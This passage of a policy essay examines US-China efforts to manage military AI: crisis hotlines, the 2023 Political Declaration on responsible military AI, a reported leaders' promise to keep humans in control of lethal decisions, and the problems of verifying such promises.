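| Maritime safety talks | Officers from both militaries | 18–20 November 2026 | No |

In September the militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They do not appear to have signed it by early December.

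Existing channels have often failed in crises. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, but the PLA did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. A fight between uncrewed boats could spread across a strait in minutes, but Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that the link requires 48 hours' notice even when both sides cooperate.

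Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled on the maritime talks. They argue that such talks last when the two sides meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and each get something useful from them. The model is sensible, but it has not protected the maritime talks from politics. China cancelled them in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

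AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But signing the memorandum or defining an incident would take them little time.

### The 2023 declaration that China did not endorse

The United States tried a multilateral approach first. In February 2023, weeks after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, the State Department official Bonnie Jenkins presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague. It set out voluntary measures, such as senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

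The February text included the American, British and French promise to keep human control over nuclear decisions. In November of that year, Breaking Defense reported that American diplomats had removed the promise after consulting other governments, because they feared it would stop some of them from endorsing the rest of the text. By then 45 other countries had joined. CNAS put the number at 54 in May 2026.

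China did not join, and Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that it wanted to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules and considered "responsibility" a politically charged word without a clear meaning.

The 2023 declaration would not have solved the verification problem even if China had joined. Governments that endorse it agree to release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out, but they decide what is appropriate, and nobody inspects them. Still, other governments could have cited it when asking how the PLA reviews its weapons.

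Stokes and Remler suggested that Trump and Xi refresh these American principles and order their militaries to work out the details. China would probably prefer a new text between the two countries to joining an American one. In Lima, China accepted Biden's sentence on nuclear weapons a year after the United States had dropped a similar one from the declaration.

### Is an unverifiable promise better than none?

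The case for the formula is that it creates expectations. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship, US officials could ask who approved the shot, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Officers and engineers in both countries could also cite the promise when arguing for a step that requires human approval. Stokes and Remler add that talks let the United States warn China how it would respond to particular actions, which could strengthen deterrence.

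Sceptics can point to the 2015 agreement in which Xi and Obama promised not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. American officials later accused China of breaking it. Companies can sometimes detect a break-in and trace it, but a ship's crew under attack has no comparable way to tell whether a human approved the shot. A 2024 article in China-US Focus warned that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce. It also questioned the value of an AI hotline, given how earlier hotlines had worked.

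The two governments may also have set a red line too early. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends leaving red lines until gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi agreed on a red line before their militaries had exchanged even basic information about autonomous weapons.

American compliance would also be easier to check than Chinese compliance, because far more is public about how American forces use AI. China might learn of an American breach from a newspaper, while the United States would have to rely mostly on spying to discover a Chinese one. The sceptics' complaint that an agreement would constrain the United States more is therefore stronger as an argument about enforcement than about wording.

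False confidence is a real danger, but mainly for politicians. A ship's captain can and should plan for Chinese drones that fire automatically, whatever Xi has promised. A president who believes the problem is solved might put off agreeing on distances, radio frequencies and incident reports. On balance, the promise seems worth having if those agreements follow, because neither side gives up much and each gains grounds to question the other.

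The formula could still make one kind of crisis worse. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warns in the same collection that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Suppose a faulty American boat fires on a Chinese one. If Chinese leaders believe that humans are always involved, they have more reason to think someone ordered the attack. The United States could explain that the boat had malfunctioned, but it would have to admit that no human had approved the shot, and so perhaps that it had broken the understanding. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that a malfunction reported promptly through the incident channel is not a breach.
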